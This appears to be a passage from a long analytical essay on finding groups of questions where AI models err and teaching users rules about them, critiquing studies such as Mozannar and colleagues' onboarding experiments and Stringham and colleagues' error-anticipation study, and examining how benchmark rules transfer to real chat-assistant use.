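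All the scores come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and direct prompting and D5 relied on GPT-4o to write the descriptions. A newer model might write better ones. But the models being tested have also improved, and one that gets nearly every MathCAMPS problem right may have no skill with an error rate above the cutoff. Researchers would then have to lower the cutoff or find harder questions. *ProbeLLM*, from February 2026, takes the second approach by generating new questions, and reports a much broader range of failures than fixed benchmarks reveal. If so, a list of known weaknesses taken from a benchmark's labels is incomplete, and a method could score perfectly against it and still miss other weaknesses.

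### People describing the groups

A judge that compares descriptions with labels cannot show whether people would draw the right conclusions from a discovered group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and an image model that detected objects in everyday photographs. They ran two search methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on photographs of five objects, such as trains and broccoli, and took 20 groups from each method. For comparison, they made 20 more groups by randomly picking photographs in which the model had missed the object.

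Each student saw 12 groups, without knowing where they came from, and wrote a sentence for each about where the model does badly. Three students described each group, which gave 180 hypotheses. The researchers then looked for photographs that fitted each hypothesis and measured the model's accuracy on them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses.

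| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students were right about a third of the time even when the group was a handful of unrelated mistakes, so without this comparison PlaneSpot's 49% would look like evidence that the method works. About half of the hypotheses based on PlaneSpot's groups were wrong by this standard, and a lesson built on those would teach people to distrust the model where it does fine.

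The students also marked how many of the 20 photographs on the screen fitted their own hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between this number and whether the hypothesis was correct. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two search methods.

They suspect that this happens because a method that looks for groups with many errors may pick out the failures within a larger category. If it returns 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza, most of which the model got wrong, every observer will notice the pizza but won't see the other pizza photographs, on which the model may have done well. SEAL's label "club reviews" failed in the same way. Several students asked for a way to see more photographs so that they could check their guesses.

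People also often disagreed with each other. The three people who saw the same group all gave the same description in only 25% of cases, and each gave a different one in 30%. A single description from a language model doesn't show this ambiguity. Stringham and colleagues' margins of error don't capture it either, because they come from running the judge three times on the same descriptions.

The study was small, and the participants were students with some training in machine learning who looked at pictures. But it tested whether the model really does worse on everything a description covers, which the match scores do not measure.

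### Do errors form a small recurring set?

The coverage figures for GPT-4o suggest that a good model's errors are scattered. This seems to conflict with *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, May 2026), which argues that failures within one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction, fall into a small set of recurring types. The paper accepts that no finite list can cover every way a language model might fail across all possible uses. But if it is right about single uses, it might be possible to compile a nearly complete list of warnings for each one.

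Arbuzov and colleagues make the claim about all possible uses in their Proposition 1. They assume a domain that keeps producing failures that no fix for earlier failures can handle, and conclude that no finite set of fixes is enough. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, and they call it a definitional result.

Proposition 2 concerns a single fixed use, which they call a patch. It gives the number of fixes, m, that would be enough to reduce the error rate on the model's difficult decisions from e to a target ε, when there are C types of failure:

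m ≥ C^(1 − ε/e)

With 17 types of failure, halving the error rate takes five fixes (√17 ≈ 4.1, rounded up), and cutting it to a tenth takes 13 (17^0.9 ≈ 12.8, rounded up).

The formula assumes that the number of failure types is finite or effectively capped, which Arbuzov and colleagues do not derive, and that each fix removes one type. Most importantly, it assumes that the m most common types account for a share of the errors equal to ln m / ln C. With m = 5 and C = 17, that share is 57%, whereas five of 17 equally common types would account for only 29%. The formula therefore assumes the concentration of errors that makes a short list worthwhile, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to measure it in a real patch.

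The main evidence offered for a small set of error categories is *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, which sorts a sample of 7,049 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. Only one failure fell under "other". But the method allows at most 25 categories, so it could not have produced a much larger set. Some categories, such as "logical reasoning error", are also so broad that a few like them would cover nearly any collection of mistakes.

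The evidence from programming has a similar weakness. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which two error types made up 86% of the failures on a coding benchmark. The more common one, AssertionError, made up 64% of the total. Python raises this error when a check fails, which on this kind of benchmark usually means that the program ran but gave a wrong result. The category therefore reveals little about what kind of mistake the model made.

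Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish the categories that researchers name from the underlying ways a model fails, and say that nobody has measured how well the categories reflect those failures.

Even if the categories are sound, they are not rules for when a model will fail, because a category such as "miscounts" describes the answer rather than the question. The remedies Arbuzov and colleagues have in mind are for developers, such as giving the model a calculator or forcing its output into a valid format. Their claim is therefore compatible with GPT-4o's results on MathCAMPS, because a model's errors can be of a few kinds and still be scattered over nearly every kind of question. Users cannot easily anticipate errors scattered this way, even though developers can fix them.

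It is also unknown whether the set stays small as more failures come in. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate that the number of known types grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, up to the cap. They set the rate from the 17 categories, assuming about 10,000 failures, which implies about 26 types at a million failures. They also consider a power law, the pattern new words follow as a text gets longer. A power law through the same point gives about 70 types at a million failures. Both curves fit the total of 17, so telling them apart would require counting the types found in successively larger samples from a single use. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, nobody has published such a count for any classification of language model errors.

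## Teaching the rules to users, and what the studies found

A correct rule helps only if users remember it and notice when a question falls under it. Researchers try to teach this through onboarding, a short lesson about an AI system that people take before using it. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag had users work through nine examples, see two similar ones after each, and write their own rule as a sentence to guide them later. Only half of the users got the descriptions right, so in 2023 Mozannar and colleagues gave people sentences that were already written.

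### The 2023 lesson

Participants first did a few practice items alone. They then read an information card describing the model's inputs and outputs, its training data, the average accuracy of the model and of people, and the model's accuracy on categories where it did unusually well or badly. After that, they did one exercise for each region.

1. The participant saw one item from the region with the model's answer, and either answered independently or pressed a button to use the model's answer.
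2. The participant then learned whether they had been right and whether the model had.
3. The next screen explained that the item belonged to a larger group. It gave the group's description, the advice to rely on the model or not, the accuracy of the model and of people on the group, and a gallery of further examples.

At the end, participants repeated every exercise they had got wrong, much as the language-learning app Duolingo brings back missed questions. The teaching emphasized examples because research suggests that people judge a new case by how similar it is to cases they remember.

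The researchers drew the practice items in step 1 only from those on which the region's advice was the best decision, so the items were not typical of their regions. If the advice was to rely on the model, the practice item was one that the model got right and a person was expected to get wrong. A participant learning to trust GPT-3.5-turbo on marketing therefore never practised on any of the 8% of marketing questions that it got wrong, and only the percentages in step 3 corrected for this.

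### Two experiments

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lesson on two tasks, with paid participants recruited online through Prolific. In one task, people looked at 20 blurred pictures taken from a car and said whether each contained a traffic light. To help them, an object-detection program called Faster R-CNN drew a box around any traffic light it detected and gave a confidence score. In the other task, people answered 15 MMLU questions and saw GPT-3.5-turbo's answer to each, with a one-sentence explanation. The lesson covered ten regions for the road pictures and seven for the MMLU questions.

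Each condition had about 50 people. One group had no lesson and worked both with the model and without it, in random order. A second group took the lesson and then worked with and without on-screen recommendations. When an item fell inside a region, the recommendation appeared next to the model's answer and repeated the region's description and advice. A third group saw the recommendations without taking the lesson. For the road pictures, a fourth group took a shortened lesson that stopped after the feedback in step 2 and used regions found by Domino. The budget did not cover this group for MMLU.

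The p-values in the table compare each row with people who worked with the model but had no lesson. The researchers adjusted them for the number of comparisons.

| Condition | Accuracy, road pictures | Adjusted p | Accuracy, MMLU | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 0.272 | 72.9% | 0.230 |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 0.455 | 52.8% | below 0.001 |
| Person with model, no lesson | 77.2% | – | 75.0% | – |
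| Shortened lesson | 80.4% | 0.261 | not run | – |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 0.206 | 69.8% | 0.101 |
| Full lesson | 82.6% | 0.042 | 74.4% | 0.792 |
| Full lesson and recommendations | 79.9% | 0.268 | 73.7% | 0.747 |

On the road pictures, the full lesson raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. Going by the standard errors, the true gain is probably between 2 and 9 points. Adding recommendations after the lesson did not help. The paper's table shows that people given both pressed "Use AI" on 66.5% of the pictures, compared with 25.5% after the lesson alone and 21.4% with recommendations alone. The 66.5% may be a misprint, since it is so far from the other two figures.

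On MMLU, the lesson made no measurable difference. The standard error was 1.7 points on each side of the comparison, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4, and the study could have missed a modest benefit.

People who saw only the recommendations did worse on MMLU than people who had no help beyond the model's answer, and worse than the model alone. Mozannar and colleagues call this effect weakly significant, with a p-value of about 0.04 before adjustment, so the evidence of harm is suggestive at best. The recommendations also added about six seconds per question. People pressed the button less often, on 34% of questions instead of 40%, but that can't explain the whole drop. If they replaced the model's answer with their own on an extra 6% of questions, and their own answers were 20 points less accurate, they would lose a little over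 one point, not five. They may have ignored the model mostly on questions it got right, or the drop may be partly chance.

### What people learned from the road pictures

The ten vague descriptions were so alike that they seem unlikely to have produced the gain on the road pictures.

The shortened lesson is the closest thing to a test of what the sentences added. People who took it reached 80.4%, so practice with feedback may account for 3.2 points of the full lesson's 5.4-point gain. Mozannar and colleagues note that the smaller gain was not significant and take this as a sign that the full lesson did more than make people familiar with the task. But a direct comparison of the two lessons shows a difference of 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9, which chance could easily produce. The shortened lesson also used another method's regions and left out the descriptions, advice and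 galleries, so even a real difference couldn't be credited to the sentences alone. Isolating their effect would require testing the full lesson with only the sentences removed, and apparently nobody has done that.

People may have learned only to use the model when the picture was unclear, which is much simpler than ten rules. That is a sensible habit, but people can learn it without error regions. Without a lesson, people pressed "Use AI" on 16.5% of the pictures, compared with 25.5% after the full lesson and 24.4% after the shortened one. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants how they had decided when to rely on the model, and had GPT-4 summarise how the answers differed between groups. According to the summary, people who had taken the full lesson used the model when they were unsure, especially when visibility was poor or objects were far away, while people without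 a lesson relied more on their own judgment.

By a rough calculation, the extra presses could account for about half of the observed gain. Nine more presses per hundred pictures is 1.8 more in a set of 20. If people would otherwise have guessed on those pictures and been right half the time, while the model was right 79% of the time, the extra presses would add about half a correct picture. The rest of the gain may come from practice or from the rules. According to GPT-4's summary, people who had taken the lesson sometimes considered the type of road and the presence of cars, which may reflect the rules, but the researchers call this analysis informal.

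### Why the MMLU lesson made no difference

Mozannar and colleagues offer two explanations for the MMLU result, and their design suggests a third.

The model was about 20 points more accurate than the participants, so ignoring it would help on few subjects. Suppose a person is right 52.8% of the time on every subject. The card gives GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy as 42% on global facts, 43% on machine learning and 44% on moral scenarios, so the person should ignore it on those three subjects and use it on the other 11. Following this rule perfectly would gain about 10 points on each of the three subjects, or 2.1 points across all 14. That would raise accuracy from the model's 72.9% to 75.0%, which people without a lesson had already reached.

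The exact match is a coincidence, since nobody is equally good at every subject. Many adults can probably do elementary mathematics better than GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 60%, and knowing when to trust themselves on it would raise accuracy by another point or two. Rules about subjects also can't capture all the possible improvement. If people and the model made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 13% of questions, so someone who always knew whose answer to choose would be right on 87%. The gap in ability therefore limits how much a rule such as "ignore the model on global facts" can help, but the team still had room to improve.

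The other explanation is that people could already tell from the model's wording when to doubt it. Mozannar and colleagues report that in many cases GPT-3.5-turbo's one-sentence explanation expressed doubt, for example by stating that the question didn't specify which president it meant. A user who reads that hardly needs a rule. But the researchers don't report how often this happened or how often the model was wrong when it did, and two of their three examples are nearly identical. The lesson also still seemed to help people with the road pictures, where they could see the model's confidence score.

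*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a newer study from October, gives another reason to doubt this explanation. Participants rated the accuracy of statements before and after reading a language model's response. Some responses disagreed indirectly, and others mixed disagreement with agreement. Most forms of disagreement did not make it reliably clear to readers that a statement was wrong. A model admitting that it can't answer is a blunter signal, but the study still shows that people can miss a warning that a model puts into words.

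The third explanation is that the people without a lesson had, in effect, taken most of it. Every participant read the information card, and the MMLU card gave the model's accuracy by subject:

| Category on the card | GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Psychology and sociology | 86% |
| Management and marketing | 85% |
| Logical fallacies | 78% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% |
| High school statistics | 59% |
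| Moral scenarios | 44% |
| Machine learning | 43% |
| Global facts | 42% |

Most of the rules in the lesson restated a subject, so they added little to this table. The table also included two warnings, about machine learning and moral scenarios, that no rule clearly covered.

The card for the road pictures was much less useful. Its largest differences in accuracy depended on the number of traffic lights in the picture. The model was right on 90% of pictures with more than five lights, 62% of those with one to four and 86% of those with none, but someone who knows the number of lights doesn't need the model. Under the conditions that people could check, such as daytime or few pedestrians, accuracy was always within five points of the model's average of 78%. People without a lesson therefore started with almost no usable information on the road pictures but a good summary on MMLU. This difference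 fits both results better than the model's expressions of doubt do, and the gap in ability could also contribute. Testing this explanation would require a group that never sees the card, which neither experiment had. If it is right, a short table of accuracy by subject may help users as much as the whole search for regions, at least on a test whose questions come with subject labels.

### A study of whether people can anticipate errors

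Stringham and colleagues suggest that the 2023 researchers may have used the wrong measure. The 2023 study measured team accuracy, which is how often a person who can see the model's answer gives the right final answer. A lesson could teach people when the model will probably fail without raising team accuracy, because they may still have no better answer. The 2025 paper instead proposes measuring error anticipation, which is how well a person can judge in advance whether to rely on the model for a given question.

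To try this out, they repeated the MMLU study with the questions and descriptions from 2023, so the lesson still concerned GPT-3.5-turbo. Participants read 20 questions, which they didn't have to answer, and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain, and why. After the lesson they went through the same 20 questions in a new order. Five of the questions matched none of the rules and were added to test whether people would apply rules where they didn't belong.

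In a pilot with six people from Prolific, some gave nonsensical reasons and others assumed they could consult other sources. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. They instead recruited 20 people from their own network, mostly doctoral students in natural language processing and their friends.

This pilot also raises the question of whether careless participants affected the 2023 studies, which used the same website. For the road pictures, Mozannar and colleagues included three unblurred pictures in each set of 20 as attention checks and excluded only people who failed all three. Someone clicking "yes" or "no" at random would fail all three one time in eight. Participants also had to pass a short test first and have a good record on the site, which would have excluded some careless people. Any who remained would have made a real effect harder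 to detect.

In the 2025 study, 18 of the 20 participants scored higher after the lesson. The average gain was significant (p = 0.0009), and the paper describes the effect size (Cohen's d = 0.88) as large. These figures are consistent if d is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains, in which case it isn't directly comparable with effect sizes from studies of two separate groups. Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science gained more (0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those with one (0.11). After the lesson, the lowest scorer got only a quarter of the questions right.

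The study had no control group. People who see the same 20 questions twice may do better the second time because they have had longer to think about them or because they have worked out what the researchers want. The researchers could have separated the effect of the rules from these other effects by having a second group read only the information card between the two rounds. The participants also knew the researchers or their friends, and many of them knew more about language models than most users do.

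### What counted as a right answer

The meaning of the result depends on how Stringham and colleagues scored the answers, which the paper describes in two ways. In the main text, participants predict when the model is likely to be wrong. In the caption to a screenshot of the test, they choose "the correct options based on the onboarding". Suppose a participant has learned not to rely on the model for global statistics and says not to rely on it for a question about literacy rates, which the model happens to answer correctly. The participant's response would be correct if scored against the onboarding but incorrect if scored against whether the model was right.

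The published numbers suggest that participants' answers were scored against the lesson rather than the model's actual results. On the five questions that matched no rule, the right answer was that no rule applied, whether or not the model succeeded. On elementary mathematics, participants scored 0.92 after a lesson that warned them about mathematical questions. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 60% of elementary mathematics questions correctly, so if its actual results were the standard, someone who always expected it to fail would score about 0.40 on an ordinary sample.

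The figures for moral scenarios show the same pattern. Participants predicted failure 16 times before the lesson and 3 times after it, and their scores were 0.64 and 0.12. With 25 answers, those are exactly the scores they would get if "the model will fail" were always the right answer. The model was right on 44% of these questions, so its actual results would probably have made "fail" the right answer for some questions and "succeed" for others.

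After the lesson, fewer participants expected the model to succeed on statistics questions, presumably because of the warning about mathematics, and their scores went down. The right answer there was therefore "the model will succeed", so the standard was not simply the rules as people would read them. It may have been the advice that IntegrAI had attached to each question, which would fit all of these results. That advice depends on whether the model does better than people, and the model may well have done better on high school statistics even though it was right only 59% of the time. The paper doesn't state this, so it is an inference. If it is correct, the study measured how well people learned the lesson's advice and matched it to questions, which is necessary but not sufficient for predicting GPT-3.5-turbo's mistakes.

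Much of the improvement may also come from people learning that "uncertain" was an acceptable answer when no rule applied, which they could hardly have known before there were any rules. Before the lesson, none of the 100 answers to the five added questions counted as right, although "uncertain" was already an option. Afterwards, 63 did. If these questions counted in the total like the others, they alone would raise the average score by 0.63 × 5/20, or about 0.16. The overall average gain must lie between the two subgroups' gains of 0.11 and 0.20.

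### Rules applied to the wrong questions

The average hides large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| High school psychology | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Marketing | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
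| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions that match no rule | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Scores also rose for public relations, business ethics and US government and politics. The lesson's descriptions mentioned every subject that improved except business ethics, and none of the four that got worse.

The lesson worked most clearly for global facts. Beforehand, almost nobody expected GPT-3.5-turbo to struggle with questions about poverty or life expectancy, and afterwards nearly everyone did. People's scores also rose on sociology, psychology, marketing and logical fallacies, but the model was right on 78% to 86% of questions in those areas, so these gains probably came mostly from people learning to trust it more. This is useful, but it doesn't reduce overreliance, the problem that the 2025 paper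 set out to address.

Stringham and colleagues suggest that scores fell on moral scenarios because participants matched these questions to the description about sociology, where the advice was to rely on the model. So they trusted the model on moral scenarios, where it was wrong more often than right. Before the lesson, they had been suitably wary in nearly two thirds of their answers. The scores on machine learning and statistics probably fell because the warning about mathematics made participants distrust the model where trusting it was scored as correct.

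A user who wrongly applies a warning looks something up unnecessarily, but one who wrongly applies advice to trust the model may accept a false answer they would otherwise have questioned. A list that mixes warnings and endorsements can therefore make users rely too much on the model in subjects the list never mentions. Teaching only the warnings would avoid this, but users would miss help where the model is strong.

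Participants were better at recognising that no rule applied, but they still got this wrong in 37% of cases. The problem would probably be worse outside a study, because a short list of rules leaves most questions uncovered. The 2023 lesson gave no practice in this because every exercise used an item from inside a region. Exercises with near misses, such as a moral scenario placed next to a sociology question, might help people see where a rule stops applying. For the moral scenarios, a table row would have been enough, since the 2023 card listed the subject by name with the model's accuracy of 44%.

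Another remedy is to have the computer match questions to regions, as the on-screen recommendations do. The system shows advice only when a question lies inside a region, so users don't have to remember or interpret the rules. Yet accuracy on MMLU was lower with these recommendations, whether or not people had taken the lesson, though neither drop was significant after adjustment. Correct matching doesn't help much if the advice is poor or the user has no better alternative.

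### Team accuracy or error anticipation

Suppose that a user alone would get 30% of global statistics questions right and GPT-3.5-turbo gets 42%. The lesson correctly teaches the user to expect the model to fail on this subject, but in the experiment the user's best option is still to accept its answer. Team accuracy stays at 42%, and a researcher who measures only that will conclude that the lesson was useless. Outside the experiment, the user could look the figure up in a minute and be right nearly every time. Some participants in the 2025 pilot assumed that they could do this, and the researchers treated it as a misunderstanding of the task.

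Team accuracy underestimates a lesson's effect whenever people have no third option. But it measures an outcome that matters, and it reflects how people respond to an answer on the screen. Error anticipation doesn't. A person can say in advance that they wouldn't use the model for global statistics, then read a confident figure with a plausible explanation and accept it anyway. The 2025 participants judged questions without seeing the model's answers, so their scores don't measure whether they would have resisted one.

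The question that participants answered also has a flaw similar to the one in team accuracy, because it asks whether they would use the AI, not whether the AI will be right. Someone who knows nothing about abstract algebra may sensibly say "I would use it" while expecting it to fail half the time. Asking for the chance that the model is right would separate the two questions and better suit the rules, which describe tendencies. Someone who knows exactly how accurate the model is on global facts should expect it to fail, but would still be wrong on 42% of the questions if the researchers scored each prediction against the model's result, whereas an estimate of "about 40%" would be correct.

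If researchers did score yes-or-no predictions against the model's results, the lesson could again improve scores only slightly. On the 14 subjects from 2023, someone who always expected GPT-3.5-turbo to be right would be correct about 73% of the time. Someone who knew its accuracy on every subject would expect it to be wrong on the three where it was right less than half the time, and would be correct about 76% of the time. A three-point gain is hard to detect with 20 people, or even with 50 in each group.

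Neither paper's main results include the most direct measure of overreliance, the share of the model's wrong answers that people accepted. Mozannar and colleagues recorded how often people used the model's answer (40.0% of MMLU questions without the lesson and 40.6% with it), but that figure combines justified and unjustified trust. A study could let people look things up, so that those who can't answer a question alone have another source to consult. It could also record how often people accept a wrong answer, how often they reject a right one, and how long they take, which would show whether a rule changes what people do.

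Both MMLU studies concern GPT-3.5-turbo, and no study from 2026 appears to have taught people failure rules for a newer model. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) comes closest. In an introductory computing course at a Finnish university, students spent a week training small language models in their browsers and watching how the output changed. Before and after, they explained in writing how and why language models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical text, and the researchers sorted these explanations into eight categories. The students learned about the general causes of errors, not which questions a particular model gets wrong, and the test did not measure when they would rely on a model.

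## Whether benchmark rules hold for requests to a chat assistant

A failure rule is a prediction that a model will get inputs of a certain kind wrong more often than others. The evidence for it comes from a benchmark, but users apply it to whatever they ask. In their mathematics, Mozannar and colleagues assume that the questions IntegrAI searches and the tasks the user will face are random draws from the same distribution. Their MMLU experiment met this assumption because participants answered questions from the same 14 subjects that the rules came from. Neither they nor Stringham and colleagues tested a rule on requests that people had thought up themselves.

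### The same description, a different mix

A rule can fail on real requests even if the model is as accurate on every kind of question as it was on the benchmark. Suppose the model errs on 70% of hard calculations, such as multiplying two five-digit numbers, and on 10% of easy ones, such as working out a tip. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, it gets 40% wrong. The ratio of wrong to right answers is then 0.67, above the cutoff of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues used, so "do not rely on the model for calculations" looks like a good rule.

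If only one calculation in ten is hard when people chat with the model, the error rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%, and the ratio of wrong to right answers is 0.19. A user who follows the rule gives up more than five right answers for every wrong one avoided, compared with one and a half on the benchmark.

Coverage, the share of all errors that fall in the group, can drop even further. Suppose calculations make up 30% of the benchmark but 5% of chats, and the model gets 10% of everything else wrong in both.

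| | Benchmark | Chats |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calculations | 300 | 50 |
| Hard ones among them | 150 | 5 |
| Calculations answered wrongly | 120 | 8 |
| Error ratio for calculations | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Other wrong answers | 70 | 95 |
| Share of all errors that are calculations | 63% | 8% |

The rule can also be more useful in chats than the benchmark suggests, if people do easy sums themselves and bring only the hard ones to the assistant. If the benchmark has mostly easy calculations, the weakness could even go unnoticed, and users who ask hard ones would get no warning.

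In this example, the error rate is 0.1 + 0.6h, where h is the share of hard questions, so the rule meets the cutoff only if at least 39% of the calculations are hard. A rule about only the hard kind would have an error ratio of 2.3 whatever the mix. In general, if the model's error rate is above the cutoff on every kind of question in a group, the group's error rate stays above it however the mix changes. EvalTree requires that a model also do badly on a cluster's larger subclusters, which comes close to checking this condition and so should make a rule more likely to hold elsewhere. However, this protects only against changes in the mix of the kinds of question that the tree separates.

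People also choose what to ask partly based on what they think the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that this can make a more capable model do worse in use. Its example compares a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Suppose users see that the first model is limited and ask it only arithmetic, but trust the second enough to ask it about all three subjects equally often. The first model is then always right, while the second is wrong a third of the time.

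Teaching users a rule also changes the mix of requests they send. People who learn not to rely on a model for calculations may still use it for those that look safe, which are probably easier. The model's error rate on these would then be lower than on the benchmark because the rule had worked. Anyone checking the rule against later chats could wrongly conclude that it was false.

### What people ask for

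A search can find only failures that its dataset contains, so it matters how closely a benchmark resembles what people ask. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes ChatGPT usage data that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. Each month, an automated classifier sorted a million messages from adults on consumer plans by topic. The table lists the results beside the closest material in MMLU. The figures for seeking information come from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), which covers the same release.

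| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Closest material in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% | School and medical subjects |
| Writing (including editing, translation and summaries) | 34.1% | 21.4% | None |
| Seeking information (facts, products, recipes) | 16.7% | 20.2% | Global Facts and other factual subjects |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | None |
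| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% | Mathematics and computer science |
| Everything else | 7.6% | 16.9% | Unclear |

Writing and images make up 30% of requests, and no search of MMLU could produce a rule about either. MMLU only partly overlaps with the other topics. Tutoring made up about 10% of all messages in a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Tutoring requests probably resemble MMLU's school subjects more than any other requests do. But a student asking about photosynthesis wants an explanation, and MMLU only tests whether a model picks the right option. Someone looking for information may want a recipe or a comparison of two phones, and MMLU has no questions like these.

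The data probably understate school mathematics, the subject of MathCAMPS, because they leave out anyone who has given an age under 18. They also leave out business accounts and OpenAI's separate coding agent, Codex. Search Engine Journal points out that the 2025 study put seeking information at 24% of use by mid-2025, whereas the new data give 18.3% for June 2025. The 2025 study used the same classifier instructions but sampled messages differently. The shares could therefore be off by several percentage points, which is too little to close the gap with MMLU.

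The mix of requests also depends on the assistant. *Hoe mensen ChatGPT echt gebruiken*, a summary of the 2025 study by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, puts programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 36% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. A correct rule about programming would therefore apply far more often for Claude's users.

Matching the dataset to real use would help only for a while. A test built in July 2024 to match the mix of topics in ChatGPT requests would now give programming, mathematics and data analysis nearly three times their proper weight. Requests are also spreading over more kinds of task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work-related messages into 165 activities, such as preparing teaching materials. The ten most common made up 56.0% of the classified work messages in early 2025 and 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026, averaged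 over 74 countries, according to Search Engine Journal. Rules about only those ten activities would leave out nearly half of work requests.

A benchmark can fail to reveal a weakness even on questions it contains. Mozannar and colleagues assume in their method that the model did not see the dataset in training, because they might otherwise overestimate its performance. That is hard to guarantee for MMLU, whose questions come from free online sources. A model that has memorised the answer to an exam question on contract law may look strong on the subject and still fail when a user describes a real contract.

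### When there are no options to choose from

Most requests to an assistant don't come with four possible answers. Even for questions that have a right answer, this changes the error rate. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions in a group and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy on four-option questions is then

a = K + (1 − K) / 4

so K = (a − 0.25) / 0.75. GPT-3.5-turbo was right on 42% of the Global Facts questions, which gives K ≈ 23%. Without the options, it would have been wrong about 77% of the time instead of 58%. Under this assumption, every group's error rate rises by a third when the options disappear.

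The order of the groups stays the same, so the model's weakest subjects on the benchmark would also be its weakest in free-form answers. But the equivalent cutoff is lower on the benchmark. An error rate of one in three in free-form answers corresponds to one in four on the benchmark, so a search with a cutoff of 0.5 would miss some groups that deserve a warning. GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate over all of MMLU was 31%, below the cutoff, and it would rise to 41% in free-form answers.

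Real models don't guess purely at random. They may rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, which would inflate their benchmark scores further. But a user asking about literacy rates may be content with "about 85%" when the exact figure is 87%, and a model writing freely can admit that it doesn't know. The calculation therefore shows the likely direction of the change better than its size.

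Many other requests have no right answer. In the 2025 study, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked the assistant to do something in 40%, and expressed something in 11%, according to Welingelichte Kringen. Two thirds of the writing requests were to improve an existing text. A revised cover letter can be better or worse, but it has no answer key, so a researcher has to decide what counts as an error before looking for groups of errors.

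People's satisfaction is one possible measure of error. The 2025 study rated conversations as good or bad, and eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives the results by topic. Good ratings outnumbered bad ones by seven to one when people were expressing themselves, but only by about two to one for technical help and for images and other media. If a bad rating counts as an error, the error ratios are 0.14 and 0.5, so technical help would just meet the cutoff used on the benchmarks.

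But satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an answer is right. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people described their experience of ChatGPT's mistakes. Most thought they could generally spot them, especially on familiar subjects, and one reported noticing incorrect points on topics they were already researching. People who don't know a subject will probably accept a wrong answer and be satisfied with it, so a search that relies on their ratings would miss errors on the subjects where users most need a warning.

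Ratings also depend on what people have heard about the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 participants worked with a GPT or Claude model on three tasks. Beforehand, they saw a page with scores for the model's reasoning, speed and creativity, but the scores were sometimes those of a stronger or weaker model. People's evaluations reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. A company could therefore change the "error regions" in its assistant's ratings by advertising it differently, even if the assistant's answers stayed the same.

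One can also check whether an answer does everything the user wanted. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) found that users expressed 2.91 expectations on average. When language models predicted these expectations, the strongest covered only about 40% of them, even when it could make far more than three predictions. The models were better at predicting expectations about organisation and presentation than expectations that required practical knowledge, awareness of rules or task-specific reasoning.

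When a request carries several expectations, the error rate depends on whether one counts missed expectations or answers that miss at least one. Suppose a user has three expectations, and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It misses 20% of the expectations, an error ratio of 0.25. But only 51% of its answers (0.8³) meet all three, so 49% miss at least one, and the ratio is 0.95. The same answers are therefore well below the cutoff when counted by expectation and far above it when counted by answer.

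A rule about unmet expectations would also need different advice. If a model tends to overlook legal requirements when drafting letters, a user who mentions the requirements may get a good letter. "State any rules that the text has to follow" would then be better advice than "do not rely on the model for letters".

### When the model or its tools change

A new model can make a list of rules obsolete. On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo had five weak groups and GPT-4o had only one. By July 2026, OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*. A user who still followed the 2023 rules would be avoiding the weaknesses of a model several generations old.

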